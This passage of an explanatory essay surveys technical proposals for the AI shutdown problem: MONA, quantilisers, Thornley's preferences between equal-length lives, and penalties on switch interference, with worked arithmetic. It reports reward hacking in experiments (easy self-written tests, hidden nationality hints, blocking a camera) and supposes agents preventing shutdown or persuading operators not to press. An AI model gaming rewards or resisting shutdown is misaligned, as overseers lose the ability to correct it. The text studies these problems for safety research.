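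Preventing shutdown has an immediate reward of −0.05, and the value of the finished task no longer counts towards that step. Training therefore favours preventing shutdown only if the overseer rates it more than 0.05 above leaving the switch alone. The overseer doesn't have to catch the system interfering with the switch, as long as they don't reward the steps that lead up to it.

#### Three tests of MONA

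Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed its own tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by a separate set of thorough tests. (The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the setting was somewhat artificial.)

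In another, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the model's decisions.

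The remaining setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one.

The problem can return if the overseer bases approval on what happens after an action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hints about nationality came back. Likewise, in the switch example, if the overseer approved of actions according to how often the task was finished afterwards, prevention would again score 0.95 and leaving the switch alone 0.70.

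#### What MONA costs

A system trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a system would have trouble learning a move like that. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

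Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in the camera grid with a trained classifier. In the data released with the original study, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated, and did what was intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath's best agent with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training. Because it mostly failed at the task, it also gives little evidence about whether a competent agent would cheat.

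The main objection to MONA is that it does nothing about harmful actions that pay off within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that an action is better than it is. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from this stage of training, so a model that has already picked up a habit of resisting shutdown from earlier training text might keep that habit.

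### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

A maximiser looks for the best action it can find, however strange. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a less extreme alternative in *Quantilizers* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a range of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions people take in similar situations. It ranks them by expected utility, then picks at random from the best tenth, or some other fraction *q*. An action can't become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour, so

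$$P_{\text{quantiliser}}(a)\le\frac{P_{\text{ordinary}}(a)}{q}.$$

Suppose one ordinary worker in a thousand would tamper with the switch. Tampering scores well, so it falls in the best tenth, but the quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. A maximiser would choose it every time. The developers don't need to know which actions are harmful, because the quantiliser makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, by whatever measure of harm they choose.

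The limit is weaker for a system that makes many decisions. Over 100 independent decisions, the bound on the probability of tampering at least once rises to

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

For ordinary behaviour the figure is about 0.095.

The risk also depends on whether the system samples single actions or whole plans. Suppose a harmful plan needs three unusual steps, each with an independent probability of 0.001, so ordinary behaviour produces the whole plan one time in a billion. Sampling each step from the best tenth could raise that probability to one in a million, while sampling whole plans from the best tenth could raise it only to one in a hundred million.

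Ryan Carey tested quantilisation in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, and it did better than the methods he compared it with. Developers can get something similar from a language model by generating ten answers and keeping the one that scores best. An answer the model gives once in a thousand times would then be chosen at most about 1% of the time.

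A quantiliser can't do much better than the best of ordinary behaviour, and having it sample from a smaller top fraction to get better results weakens the protection. If it samples from the best thousandth, the bound on the probability of tampering becomes 0.001/0.001 = 1, which doesn't limit tampering.

The main objection is that ordinary behaviour has to be safe already. If the starting point is a language model that resists shutdown in 5% of its answers, sampling from the best tenth of those answers could raise the rate to 50%. Data from careful human workers would be a better starting point, but there may be none for tasks that people can't do.

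### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley proves three theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard. Roughly, an agent that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which it prefers. An agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

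One remedy is to reward the system for shutting down. If shutdown is worth 1, the same as the finished task, the system has no reason to interfere. But it can gain a reason if the value of the task changes in either direction. If the system finds a better way to do the task, worth 1.2, and preventing shutdown reduces the reward by 0.05, then preventing it is worth 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15. Leaving the switch alone, with a 0.3 chance of shutdown, is worth 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.14, so the system prevents shutdown. If the task turns out to be worth only 0.8, and causing a shutdown also reduces the reward by 0.05, the system gets 0.95 by causing one and 0.86 by leaving the switch alone, so it causes a shutdown.

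Patience has a similar effect. Suppose the task pays off 100 steps from now and the system discounts future value by 1% per step. The finished task is worth $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ to it today, so preventing shutdown is worth up to 0.11. With a 2% discount, preventing shutdown is worth only up to 0.04, and the system would leave the switch alone. But a system that discounts the future that steeply is less useful for long projects.

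Thornley's own proposal relies on the preferential gaps he defended against the coherence argument. He wants to train agents that have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, and no preference between courses that end at different times. An agent like this compares its options separately for each length of life:

| | Leaves the switch | Prevents shutdown |
|---|---|---|
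| If shutdown comes before it finishes | 0 | −0.05 |
| If it runs until the task is finished | 1 | 0.95 |

Leaving the switch alone is better in both rows. Prevention makes the second row more likely, but the agent gives no weight to that, so it would only lose 0.05 by preventing it.

This works only if both rows remain possible whatever the agent does. If the agent were certain that prevention would succeed, it would be comparing lives of different lengths. It has no preference between those, so it might choose at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent will never be that certain.

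#### Training and testing these agents

To train an agent not to prefer one shutdown time over another, Thornley and colleagues give it less reward when it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time, and don't let it remember which lengths it chose before. The agent learns to vary the length at random while still doing well at its task. They reported in 2025 that this worked for simple agents that collected coins in small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. These agents were still good at collecting coins, so the training made them only slightly less useful. It is much less clear whether a language-model agent with a large range of options would learn the same pattern.

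If training teaches the agent to treat a flat battery like a shutdown, it won't use any resources to keep its battery charged. Developers would need it to be indifferent to whether operators switch it off but still look after its equipment.

Thornley recognises some exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because that was the most convenient place. He thinks several separate switches would deal with this, since the agent wouldn't be trying to block them all. An agent might also take escaping shutdown as evidence of its own power. If it then expected the finished task to be worth 1.2 after preventing shutdown, the second row would favour prevention by 1.15 to 1, and the two rows would disagree. He expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because escaping with very little effort would be even better evidence of the agent's power, and such an attempt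 would probably fail.

The agent might also build other agents to help it, and these might not share its indifference to shutdown. Thornley replies that exact copies would share it, and that the agent could copy itself more easily than it could train something new. This is less reassuring if the agent needs a different kind of helper.

### Scoring conduct as well as results

Instead of removing the preference for staying on, developers could give the system another preference that outweighs it. If interfering with the switch carries a penalty *k*, prevention is worth 0.95 − *k*, and the system leaves the switch alone when *k* is greater than 0.25. The penalty has to keep up with the stakes. For a task worth 10, it has to be greater than

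$$0.3\times 10-0.05=2.95.$$

A huge penalty can keep the system from working on the task at all. Suppose *k* is 10,000 and any work on the task carries a one in 10,000 chance of accidentally interfering with the switch. The expected penalty is 1, which cancels the whole value of the finished task, so the system does nothing.

If the penalty applies only when the operators press the switch and the system keeps running, the system can avoid it by persuading them not to press. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* pointed out that a preference for the press and the shutdown to go together is satisfied if neither happens, whereas people want the press to cause the shutdown. Penalising all influence on the operators would go too far, because they may need the system's honest answers to decide whether to switch it off.

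Byrnes's broader preference, for humans to remain in control, would avoid the need to write out such rules. He suggests that if a plan led somewhere so unusual that "in control" no longer had a clear meaning, the system could give the plan a lower score or ask a person. He reports no tests of this. The experiments with clearer shutdown instructions come closest, since telling a model that shutdown takes priority has an effect like raising *k*. The instructions worked for three models on simple problems, where it was obvious what allowing shutdown meant.

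Byrnes also considers whether the system would remove the penalty from its own code. To do so deliberately, it would have to plan to escape human control, and that plan would score badly under the penalty. He admits that this doesn't stop the system from removing the penalty by accident.

A system with two aims is less useful because it will achieve less of either than a system that has only that aim. Byrnes regards this as a fact about competition rather than a flaw in the design. But it gives a developer who is behind its rivals a reason to lower *k*, and in this example the system makes the same choice at any value below 0.25 as it would with no penalty.
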